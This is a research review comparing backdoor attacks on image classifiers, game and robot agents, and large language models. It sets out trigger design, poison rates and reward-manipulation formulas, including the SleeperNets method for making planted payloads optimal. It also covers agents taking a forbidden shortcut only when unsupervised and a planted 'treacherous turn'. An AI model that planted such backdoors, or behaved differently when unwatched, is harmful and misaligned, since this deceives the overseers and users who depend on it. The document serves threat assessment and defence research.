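# Backdoors in large language models and in reinforcement learning agents: what carries over, and how large the threat is

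## What a backdoor is, and what the comparison asks

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained or edited into it and that appears only when a chosen signal is present. When the signal is absent, the network does its ordinary job about as well as one with no backdoor, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, in small agents that play games or steer simulated robots, and in large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots and coding assistants.

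How far results from small agents apply to language models is an open question. In *Backdoors in DRL* (May 2025), Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues trained backdoored agents in four simulated environments: three grid worlds and a driving task for a simple robot. They called these "distinctly toy problems", useful for testing an idea but not yet for measuring the damage an attack might do. They suggested that researchers could judge the threat to society by studying robots, self-driving cars, cybersecurity and large language models.

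Experiments on language models were already well under way. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the toy-environment study, found 65 papers that met its criteria. So the research mainly lacked a comparison showing which findings about toy agents also hold for language models, and how large a danger those findings add up to.

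### The stop sign and the sticker

The standard example comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks it only by measuring its accuracy on pictures she has kept back. Their network found traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To plant the backdoor, they copied training photographs of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and labelled the copies as speed limits. They then trained the network on the original and altered photographs together.

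The yellow square is the trigger, which is the input pattern, word or situation that switches on the hidden behaviour. The payload is what the model does once triggered, in this case reading a stop sign as a speed limit. The doctored pictures are the poison, and the poison rate is the share of the training data or training steps that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task without a trigger.

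On the sign detector, the attack success rate was 90.3%. Average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so the customer's check would have passed. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign this way, but it showed that a physical object could work as the trigger.

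Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs hid part of this loss in the average. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the attack still worked when doctored images made up only 10% of the training set. Adding more doctored images raised both the attack's success rate and the error on clean digits.

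Fendley and colleagues write the attack success rate as an average over $N$ triggered tests:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(y_i,\; M(T(x_i))\big)$$

Here $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x_i$, $M$ is the poisoned model, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $F$ scores the output from 0 for failure to 1 for success. For a sign classifier $F$ is trivial, because the label is either "speed limit" or something else. For a model that writes paragraphs, somebody has to decide what counts as the payload, and a score may fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The same reported percentage can therefore measure different things in two studies.

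### An agent that learns from reward

A classifier gives one answer per picture. A reinforcement learning agent makes a chain of decisions and learns from how they turn out. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state; it picks one of the moves open to it, the action; and it gets back a number, the reward, along with a new state. On a grid, the state might be the squares in view, the actions "forward", "turn left" and "turn right", and the reward a positive number for reaching the goal and zero for anything else. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep reinforcement learning (the "DRL" of Ashcraft and colleagues' title) a neural network plays that part, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward it can expect:

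$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ashcraft and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their grid worlds, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

Such an agent has no labels to doctor. Its training data are the situations it meets and the rewards that follow, so Ashcraft and colleagues poisoned the environment instead: in some copies of the task they inserted the trigger and paid the agent for the wrong outcome. What they were after is a policy with two faces, which *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, writes as a pair of conditions:

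$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot\mid x)\approx\pi^{cl}(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot\mid f(x))\approx\pi^{tar}(\cdot\mid f(x))$$

On an ordinary input $x$, the backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ behaves like a clean policy $\pi^{cl}$. When the function $f$ has added the trigger, $\pi^{bd}$ behaves like the attacker's target policy $\pi^{tar}$. The trigger may appear in a single step, like the yellow square, or span several steps, like a sequence of moves by another agent.

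Attack success is harder to measure with agents than with traffic signs. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) checks whether the agent takes one fixed action whenever the trigger appears. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it measures how far the agent's action is from the target. Ashcraft and colleagues score each episode by where the agent ends up.

Ashcraft and colleagues focused mainly on in-distribution triggers, which can occur naturally in a model's inputs, so nobody has to tamper with its sensors or input channel. This helps an attacker, because arranging objects in front of a robot is easier than breaking into its camera feed. But the trigger may also turn up in the victim's own tests and reveal the backdoor. The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers is not sharp, and Ashcraft and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined it rigorously.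 They count the sticker on the stop sign as out-of-distribution because viewing angle, lighting and camera type can all spoil it, even though the real Post-it note needed no tampering with the camera.

### How a language model learns

The grid-world agents start with random weights and learn their whole task through reinforcement learning. A language model goes through several kinds of training, each starting from the network the previous one produced.

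Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Its developers then trained it the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of software agents at work, in a stage many developers call mid-training.

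Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes three common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict good responses to example prompts. Preference training, such as direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to shift the model towards responses like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own answers, and a program checks each one and rewards the model if it is correct.

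*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained using the methods in that order. Pretraining, including mid-training, took about 47 days and post-training about 9, and the whole run would have cost about $2.75 million at market prices for the chips. Other developers use a different order. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, each in its own field, merged them into one network, and then fine-tuned that network on examples. A backdoor planted in pretraining therefore has to survive a sequence of training steps that the attacker may not know.

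Reinforcement learning also works differently when the learner is a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the differences for training on human preferences. The policy begins as a pretrained model, the reward often comes from a second network that has learned what people prefer, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and there is no discounting. A model trained this way has little in common with a grid-world agent, but a model trained to act has more. In K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning, the model works in a sandbox, with a search engine or in conversation with a simulated user, and a checker scores the outcome, so training again involves a loop of state, action and reward. Results from toy agents are most likely to apply to this kind of training, if they apply to language-model training at all.

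### What makes a threat large

An attack success rate of 90% is weak evidence of danger by itself. The size of the threat depends on at least five quantities. This five-part division is the report's own, though parts of it overlap with the measures that Fendley and colleagues define.

1. The access and cost needed to plant the backdoor. In *BadNets* the attacker controls the entire training run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, allow theirs only to slip documents into the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) judged poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, precisely because they need some control over training.

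2. Survival through later training. Fendley and colleagues call this persistence and measure it as the attack success rate after the model has changed. Gu and colleagues took an American sign network whose backdoor made it misread any sign, and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Before retraining, the trigger had pushed accuracy down to 1.3%. Afterwards accuracy was 61.6% with the trigger and 74.9% without it, so the backdoor survived, much weakened.

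3. How often the trigger can occur in use. Hu and colleagues compare a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the model will read it, with ordinary text that arises on the victim's machine by itself.

4. The harm per activation, multiplied by the number of systems affected. A grid-world agent that walks into a hazard loses an episode; a coding agent, meaning a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands, could run an attacker's program. As for numbers, Fendley and colleagues report more than 250 million downloads for the four most popular models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Downloads are not deployed systems, but they show how far one bad file could travel.

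5. The chance of detection beforehand. Accuracy tests on clean data are close to useless here, since the attacker designs the backdoor to pass them. Once a victim does become suspicious, Ashcraft and colleagues expect the model to go in the bin and the attack to fail.

These quantities roughly multiply, so a value near zero for any necessary step makes the threat small, however bad the rest look. Detection enters the product as the chance of escaping it. The quantities are not independent, though. A trigger that occurs often does more harm but is also more likely to show up in testing, and an attacker who adds more poisoned data to help a backdoor survive gives the people who filter training data more to find.

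The poison rate can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Poisoning a tenth of a percent of K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 15 billion tokens, whereas poisoning a fixed number of documents takes the same effort whatever the size of the corpus.

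### What would count as carrying over

A result from toy agents can carry over to language models in a strong sense, a weak one, or hardly at all.

If the two fields share only a vocabulary, hardly anything carries over. Fendley and colleagues complain that research on language models borrowed ill-fitting terms from image classification. "Stealthy", for instance, means in some papers that the poison is hard to spot and in others that there is little of it. NIST's definition of backdoor poisoning still refers to causing a model to "misclassify" inputs, which is an odd description of an agent that runs a harmful command. Two papers that both report a stealthy attack with a high success rate may therefore have no findings in common.

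Matching numbers would be the strongest kind of agreement between studies, but we can rarely check for it because studies measure both poisoning and success differently. Gu and colleagues measured poisoning in images, Ashcraft and colleagues in parallel copies of the environment (two of every ten), and Hu and colleagues in tokens of text. Hu and colleagues also give their model 32 tries at each prompt and, in their headline figures, record a success if the payload appears at least once. If each try had an independent 2% chance of producing the payload, this method would report a success rate of about 48%. The method is defensible for a deployed agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, but its results aren't comparable to a success rate per image or per episode.

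The middle case is a qualitative match, where an effect points the same way in both kinds of system when researchers test the same claim. For example, both the traffic-sign network and the grid-world agents can carry a backdoor and still do well on clean tests. Other findings could fail to transfer, or even reverse. In-distribution triggers might be hard for a small agent to learn but easy for a language model trained on trillions of words. A qualitative match is enough for a developer to decide what to test for, but estimating the threat requires measuring access, survival, trigger frequency, harm and detection in language models themselves.

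## Experiments in grid worlds and video games

Early work on backdoors in game-playing agents used triggers similar to the yellow square on the stop sign. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play five Atari games from the screen image. Their trigger was a grey patch of three by three pixels in a corner where nothing in the game happens. They altered the rewards to teach the agents a response to the patch.

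### Paying an agent to misbehave

They considered two attackers. The strong attacker runs the training, as an outside firm might for a customer, and can change the picture the agent receives, the action it takes and the reward it gets. The weak attacker can only tamper with the game, for instance by hacking the simulator, so it can change the picture and the reward but not the action. Neither can change the network's design or the learning algorithm.

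The agents learned by an actor-critic method, which uses two networks. The policy network chooses the action. The value network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over all the actions it might take in that state.

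In the targeted version of the attack, the payload is one fixed action. Whenever the patch was on the screen, Kiourti and colleagues set the reward to +1 if the agent took that action and to −1 otherwise. Ordinary rewards also ranged from −1 to +1, so the altered rewards were not unusual in size.

In Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, the attack failed without the −1 reward. A simplified calculation that ignores later rewards shows why. If the agent picks the target action with probability $p$ when it sees the patch, the value of that state is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so the advantage of the target action is $1 - (2p - 1) = 2(1-p)$. This stays positive until the agent always takes the target action. If the attacker only gives +1, the value network learns to assign a high value to every screen with a patch, and the target action looks no better than average. Theorists have since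 proved that even a fixed pair of rewards can fail in some environments.

For the targeted attack, Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of the 80 million screens an agent saw in training, a poison rate of 0.025%, and spread them evenly across training. When the patch was present, the agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time in all five games. When the researchers instead packed all 20,000 altered screens into the beginning, middle or end of a Breakout run, the attack failed. When they altered a million screens, or 1.25%, the agent never learned to play.

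In an untargeted version, the attacker replaced the agent's action with a random one whenever the patch appeared and always gave a reward of +1. The agent learned to act almost at random when it saw the patch. This took between 80,000 and 320,000 altered screens, depending on the game, but a detector that recovered the patch from a targeted agent missed it in an untargeted one.

Attack success rates were almost identical in Breakout and Crazy Climber, with agents choosing the target action nearly every time, but the damage was quite different. Kiourti and colleagues counted how many consecutive screens had to show the patch before the agent lost a life. In Breakout the average was 24 for the strong targeted attack and 27 for the weak one, against 822 for a normally trained agent shown the same patch. In Crazy Climber the averages were 423 and 483, against 664 for the normal agent, with standard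 deviations of more than 440, so the backdoored agents hardly died sooner. However, they scored no points in that time, while the normal agent scored 13,870.

Without the patch, the backdoor was hard to notice. In *TrojDRL* (2019), the preprint of the same study, backdoored Breakout agents survived for an average of 621 to 741 screens in clean games, compared with 613 for the normal agent. Researchers still use the design. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, built its backdoored Atari agents to the same specification and found that it typically took at least seven bad steps in a row to make them fail.

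### Triggers that belong to the environment

A grey patch of this kind never appears in Atari games, so an attacker could use it against a deployed agent only by tampering with the agent's input. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) asked whether the environment could supply the trigger instead. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern found in observations the environment can produce, such as a ball at a certain place moving at a certain speed. They called a trigger outside this set "simple"; later papers call it out-of-distribution.

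They also simplified the training by treating the normal behaviour and the payload as two tasks, rather than inserting false rewards into ordinary play. One agent practised both tasks in parallel copies of the environment, some clean and others with the trigger and an altered reward. This often worked with 10% to 20% triggered data.

Their first test used Atari Boxing with an out-of-distribution trigger, a greyed-out corner of the screen. In the triggered copies of the game, they reversed the sign of the reward, so the agent earned more by being hit than by hitting. It averaged 52 points in clean matches and −60 in triggered ones. Their second test used an in-distribution trigger in a grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The trigger was a set of lava squares that met the main river of lava in a cross or T shape. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100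 clean episodes and walked into the trigger pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones.

A third test started with trained agents. In the game Pursuit, four agents work together to surround a target. Ashcraft and Karra trained one of them for about 1.2 million more frames with a changed reward, and it learned to stop one step short of surrounding the target. They reported the reward it collected instead of a success rate, so this result is harder to compare with the others. It shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to an agent that has already been trained, for example by fine-tuning a downloaded model and passing it on.

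### LavaWorld as a worked example

In May 2025, Ashcraft and colleagues described four environments that extend this work. They came out of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the team first considered Atari agents but found the pixel patch too similar to the image backdoors it was already building. It chose small grid worlds instead because they were easy to customise.

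In LavaWorld, the simplest of the four, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava crosses the grid, with a single gap. Stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, and it sees only a window of seven by seven squares ahead of it, with three numbers describing each square. Its ordinary reward is

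$$R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is the goal}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the maximum length of an episode, 250 steps here. An agent that reaches the goal at step 25 earns 0.91, and one that never gets there earns nothing.

The trigger in LavaWorld is out-of-distribution. It multiplies every number in the agent's view by a constant, or adds a constant to it, which produces values the grid never generates. The payload is to walk into the lava. In the poisoned copies, entering any lava square pays a positive reward and reaching the goal pays zero. A formula that fits this description is

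$$\bar R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is lava}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula printed in the paper differs from this description. It replaces the ordinary reward $R$ with $1 - R$ only when $R$ is positive, so it would give no reward for entering lava, where $R$ is zero, and a small reward for reaching the goal. Reese and colleagues print the same formula, but they too explain in words that the triggered agent is rewarded for entering the lava. Only the verbal description matches what the agents learned to do.

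The researchers trained one network on ten parallel copies of LavaWorld, eight clean and two poisoned. They used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to adjust the network to earn more reward overall. To do well in all ten copies, it had to tell normal numbers from altered ones, and head for the goal when they were normal and the lava when they were altered. Every 100,000 frames, the researchers paused training to test the agent on 100 episodes. They stopped when it reached the goal in more than 98% of clean episodes and entered lava in more than 95% of triggered ones, or after 5 million frames.

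They reported results for 119 backdoored agents of two network designs. On average, these agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of clean episodes and walked into lava in 98% of triggered ones. The paper gives no triggered results for clean LavaWorld agents. An agent that suddenly receives nonsense numbers might well walk into lava anyway, so it is unclear how much of the 98% is due to the backdoor. The average triggered reward of 0.94 to 0.95 does suggest that the agents reached the lava quickly, in roughly ten steps if the reward shrinks with time as in the formula above.

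Two poisoned copies in ten is a far higher rate than Kiourti and colleagues' 0.025%, and Ashcraft and colleagues called their own approach "arguably inefficient". Yet LavaWorld agents coped with 20% while 1.25% ruined a Breakout agent, probably because the poison was placed differently. In the Atari experiments, altered screens appeared in the middle of ordinary games, so a false reward also changed the agent's estimates for the clean screens just before it. In LavaWorld, the poisoned episodes were separate from the clean ones. A defender can therefore learn little from a poison rate without knowing how the attacker arranged the poison.

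### Three environments with in-distribution triggers

Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over the grid at random. The main trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which rarely appears by chance, and the payload is to step into one of those five. The experiment was harder to run because an agent might reach the goal without ever looking towards the cross. The researchers therefore placed the cross in or near the agent's view and recorded whether the agent had seen it. They also started each agent on a smaller, clean grid with five lava squares, and introduced the 8:2 mix only once the agent played well.

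The backdoored agents analysed in the paper reached the goal in every clean episode, to the nearest percent, and stepped into the cross in 93% of triggered ones. Clean agents, which had not been trained to respond to crosses, scored 23% to 25% on the same triggered test, so the backdoor added about 70 percentage points. The paper does not explain the clean agents' scores. The scoring method may account for part of them, since reaching the goal counts as correct when the agent never saw the trigger.

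In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with a ball or a key and goes down a corridor to a fork with a ball on one side and a key on the other. It earns a reward for choosing the object it saw in the room. It cannot see the room from the fork, so its network needs a memory. Each wall square takes one of six colours at random in every episode. The trigger is one exact colouring of certain squares, and the payload is to choose the wrong object.

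The main version of this trigger covers nine wall squares near the fork. Each has six possible colours, so there are $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ possible patterns, and a random episode has about a one in ten million chance of matching the attacker's. Someone who tested the agent on a million random episodes would have roughly a 9% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. A second version uses three squares in the starting room, which gives $6^3 = 216$ possible patterns, so the trigger would appear about five times in a thousand random episodes. Both versions count as in-distribution because the definition requires only that a pattern can occur, however rarely.

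These odds assume that the agent responds only to the exact pattern. At first, the agents often chose the wrong object when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger. If an agent responded to every pattern that differed from the trigger in at most two of the nine squares, 946 patterns would set it off, and one of them would appear in about one random episode in 10,650. The researchers reduced these false alarms by showing the trigger with a few squares recoloured in four of the eight clean copies and rewarding the agent there for behaving normally. So an attacker who wants a rare in-distribution trigger may need to control some of the clean training as well as the poisoned part.

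The fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, is a physics simulation in which a three-wheeled robot drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while teal cubes move around. The robot senses distances and directions with a simulated laser scanner. The trigger is two cubes that keep fixed positions relative to the robot, for example one on each side, and the payload is to drive to the red circle. The researchers swapped the roles of the two circles in the reward function, including the small rewards the robot normally gets for moving in the right direction. Backdoored robots succeeded in 98% of both clean and triggered episodes, while clean robots drove to the red circle in only 3% to 4% of triggered episodes.

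The cubes are a borderline case of an in-distribution trigger. Two wandering cubes could easily flank the robot for a moment, but they would almost never stay in that position for a whole drive. The networks in this experiment received one scan at a time and had no memory, so each input could have occurred naturally. If the robot remembered the last minute, its input would be a sequence that would almost never occur by chance.

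### Selected models and failed runs

The success rates for the first three environments cover only models the researchers selected for having learned both behaviours. In Colorful Memory, they selected only models with a 100% success rate, so the reported 100% follows from the selection. The 98% for Modified Safety Gymnasium is the most trustworthy of the four rates because it covers every model in that experiment. The paper also reports how many agents reached a 95% success rate on the triggered task in a wider set of runs, with more triggers and training settings.

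| Environment | Trigger | Clean success, reported models | Attack success rate, reported models | All backdoored runs reaching 95% when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Altered numbers in the agent's view | 98–99% | 98% | 242 of 450 (53.8%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Cross of lava squares | 100% | 93% | 99 of 741 (13.4%) |
| Colorful Memory | Pattern of wall colours | 100% | 100% | 242 of 360 (67.2%) |
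| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two cubes in fixed positions | 98% | 98% | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

In Randomized LavaWorld, most of the agents that failed to learn a reliable backdoor would have looked harmless, because they still did the clean task well. Of the 741 backdoored runs, 622 reached the 95% standard on the clean task. At most 99 of those also learned the payload to that standard, which leaves at least 523 without a reliable backdoor. An agent that obeyed the trigger 80% of the time would count as a failure here but would still be unsafe to use.

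How much these failures protect a victim depends on who controls the training. An attacker who trains the model can discard the failures and release a success. At a 13.4% success rate, he would need about seven and a half runs on average, which takes little compute for a grid-world agent. An attacker who can only tamper with somebody else's training gets one try and cannot tune the settings until the backdoor works, so a 13.4% rate is a real obstacle. The percentages don't predict either attacker's success rate, though, because they mix good settings with bad ones, and a competent attacker would avoid the bad ones.

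Ashcraft and colleagues concluded that in-distribution triggers can be harder for agents to learn. Results from the two lava worlds support this: 53.8% of runs succeeded with the out-of-distribution trigger and 13.4% with in-distribution ones. Results from the other two environments conflict with it, since both used in-distribution triggers and did better than LavaWorld. All four environments have different tasks, and some use different networks or learning algorithms, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the trigger. The robot's near-perfect record may be partly due to its reward, which gave it feedback at every step, while the grid-world agents earned nothing until an episode ended. A fair test would train agents on both types of trigger in the same environment with the same settings.

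In Colorful Memory, only 50.0% of clean runs learned the ordinary task to the 95% standard, compared with 86.1% of backdoored runs. The researchers suggested that the extra training needed for the payload also improved normal performance. Whatever the reason, a defender cannot assume that a backdoor will lower performance on the ordinary task.

### Planted and spontaneous treachery

All of these agents misbehaved because someone rewarded them for it. The TrojAI team also wanted to know whether an agent might develop hidden behaviour by itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a case, which he called a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates with its overseers while it is weak and turns on them once it is strong enough to get away with it. From the outside, this would look much like a backdoor triggered by the gain in power.

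Stuart Armstrong's 2016 blog post *A toy model of the treacherous turn* turned the idea into a small game. The agent's goal is to collect hearts, which a shopkeeper makes with a machine and trades for crystals. The agent could get unlimited hearts by getting rid of the shopkeeper and using the machine itself. In 2018 Michaël Trazzi programmed a version, *A gym gridworld environment for the treacherous turn*, with episodes of 200 steps. For the first 100 steps, the agent's bow hits the shopkeeper only half the time, and a miss brings a large penalty. After that, the agent gets a bow that never misses.

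Trazzi's agent did make a treacherous turn, collecting crystals for 100 steps and then killing the shopkeeper. But it used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every situation and has no neural network. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent had in effect memorised one sequence of moves for one fixed layout. It failed completely if it started from a different square.

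They then tried neural networks. They shuffled the layout between episodes and adjusted the rewards so that treachery always earned more than honest work once the agent had the better bow. The agents never turned treacherous. Those that learned to collect crystals stopped exploring and kept collecting them, even when another option would have earned more reward.

Planting the same behaviour was much easier. Ashcraft and colleagues treated the better bow as the trigger and trained agents in four clean and four poisoned copies of the game. In clean copies, the agent never had the bow and earned rewards for the crystal task. In poisoned copies, it had the bow from the start and earned rewards only for removing the shopkeeper and taking hearts. The agent behaved as intended in all 100 test episodes in each setting. The researchers also tested giving it the bow partway through an episode, which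 had not happened in training. In 88% of those episodes, it left the shopkeeper alone before it had the bow and shot at him afterwards. The figure was 75% for a variant with more restricted starting positions and 89% for an agent that learned by copying a scripted expert.

So a small network can hold both behaviours and switch between them mid-episode, and the hard part was finding the treacherous one by trial and error. The failed attempts are therefore weak evidence against spontaneous treachery. These agents began with random weights and struggled even with the crystal task, so they were unlikely to find a plan that required killing the shopkeeper at the right moment. The successful backdoors are equally weak evidence of how often such behaviour arises unprompted, since the researchers supplied the incentive and put the agent where it could find it.

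A second environment in the same study complicates the distinction between planted and spontaneous behaviour. In Absent Supervisor, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent can reach its goal by a short path across a forbidden square or a longer path around it. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for crossing the square only if one is. Ashcraft and colleagues had the supervisor appear in half the episodes, and their agents learned to take the long path when watched and the short path when alone, with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted this as a planted backdoor because the mix of episodes resembled their clean and poisoned training.

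But having the supervisor present half the time was part of the original design. Leike and colleagues had already trained two standard agents on the game in 2017, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was away. Nobody had tried to plant this behaviour; the reward just didn't punish it in the supervisor's absence. The same training can therefore produce a "backdoor" or an "accident", depending on what the person who wrote the reward intended, and nobody could tell the two apart by testing the finished agent. More capable systems can also misbehave in this game without anyone planting the behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version to four language models, and all four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there.

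### The reach of these designs

Toy agents are cheap enough to train many times. The convergence figures come from 3,157 training runs, including both clean and backdoored agents. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that one full run of Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, and at that price 3,157 language models would cost about $8.7 billion. Small agents are therefore useful for measuring how often an attack fails and for testing the effect of one setting at a time. Experiments on them have also shown that a network can have a hidden second behaviour without getting worse at its first, and that an arrangement of ordinary objects can trigger the hidden behaviour.

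Each of these networks had only one task, however, and the payload was usually the reverse of that task, such as losing the match, entering the lava or choosing the other object. The attacker could define it by changing a line or two of the reward. A language model has thousands of abilities, and an attacker may want it to combine several of them in a way that no simple reward describes. The backdoor would also have to leave the model's other abilities intact, and a clean success rate on one maze doesn't show whether it would.

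The attacker also controlled the reward in all of the planted cases, and usually the rest of the training too. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) compared attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents and found that existing methods generally assumed access to the training infrastructure. Researchers are starting to assume less access, and the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* does not alter the reward. But someone who only publishes web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them for training has no access to any reward, so the results with altered rewards do not apply to that attacker.

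A backdoor planted in a language model's pretraining would have to survive later training. None of the grid-world or Atari experiments measured whether a backdoor survives it, because nobody trained the agents any further after the attacker had finished. Pursuit came closest, since the attacker there added a backdoor to a clean agent, but nobody then trained the backdoored agent for an honest purpose.

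## What has been proved about planting and finding backdoors

The fixed rewards in TrojDRL worked in five Atari games, but Kiourti and colleagues did not prove that such rewards would work in other tasks. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that fixed rewards fail in some tasks. They then designed a reward that changes with the agent's expected future reward, and proved that an agent trained on it does best by learning the backdoor.

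### Two tasks in which a fixed reward fails

Rathbun and colleagues write the attacker's two goals, a reliable payload (attack success) and normal performance without the trigger (stealth), as

$$\text{success: }\max\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{+}(a^{+}\mid\delta(s))\big]\qquad\text{stealth: }\min\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|V_{\pi^{+}}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

Here $\delta$ adds the trigger to a state $s$, $a^{+}$ is the target action, $\pi^{+}$ is the backdoored policy, and $\pi$ is a clean one. $V$ is a policy's expected total reward in the ordinary task, starting from $s$.

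A fixed reward pays $+c$ for the target action in a triggered state and $-c$ for anything else. Suppose the target action ends the game, while the alternative keeps the agent alive and earning $c$ at every later step. With $c=1$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the two choices at a triggered start are worth

$$Q(\text{target})=1,\qquad Q(\text{survive})=-1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=-1+\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=8$$

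The agent takes the penalty and survives, so the attack fails. The paper's appendix has 9 instead of 8 because its sum starts one step too early. With the sum corrected, the fixed reward fails in this game when $\gamma$ is above 2/3; the threshold in the appendix is 1/2.

A larger bonus would outbid survival in this particular game. But for any bonus the attacker picks, some other game pays more for surviving, and large bonuses harm stealth. Rathbun and colleagues show this with a game that has a fast and a slow route to the same finish, where the slow route has one extra stop. If the trigger appears at that stop with probability $\beta$, the agent can collect the bonus there. Suppose finishing pays 1. The slow route then becomes the better one whenever

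$$\beta c>1-\gamma$$

For the agent to dawdle even when it sees no trigger, the trigger would have to appear on more than 1% of steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=1$, far above the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues used. At $c=40$, any rate above 0.025% is enough. The agent's owner might notice the dawdling.

### A reward that cancels the future

The solution in *SleeperNets* is to subtract from the reward whatever the agent expects to earn later. In a triggered state $s_p$, the attacker pays

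$$R'(s_p,a,s')=\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $s'$ is the next state. The agent values an action at its immediate reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, so the future cancels out:

$$V(s_p)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_p)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]=\pi(a^{+}\mid s_p)$$

The value of a triggered state therefore equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. In the survival game, an ordinary surviving state is worth 10, so the attacker sets the reward for choosing to survive to −9. That choice is then worth 0 in total, while the target action is worth 1.

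The attacker also corrects the reward on the step just before a trigger by adding the value the next state would have had without the trigger, minus its value with the trigger. States without a trigger then keep their normal values, and the agent has no incentive to delay.

It can then be proved that a policy is optimal in the triggered states of the doctored task if and only if it always takes the target action there, and that it is optimal in the ordinary states if and only if it is also optimal in the original task. An agent that learns the doctored task perfectly therefore meets both of the attacker's goals.

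The proof needs several assumptions:

- The trigger never appears in an ordinary state, and each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state.
- The attacker can read and change both the states and the rewards, and knows how much the agent expects to earn from every state.
- The learner actually reaches the optimum.

No attacker knows exactly what rewards the agent expects, so in practice the attacker estimates them. He breaks into the machine that runs the training and, after each episode, adds up the rewards that followed each step. He then inserts the trigger into a few stored states and changes their rewards before the network learns from them, so the agent never sees the trigger while it is acting.

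### The test in six environments

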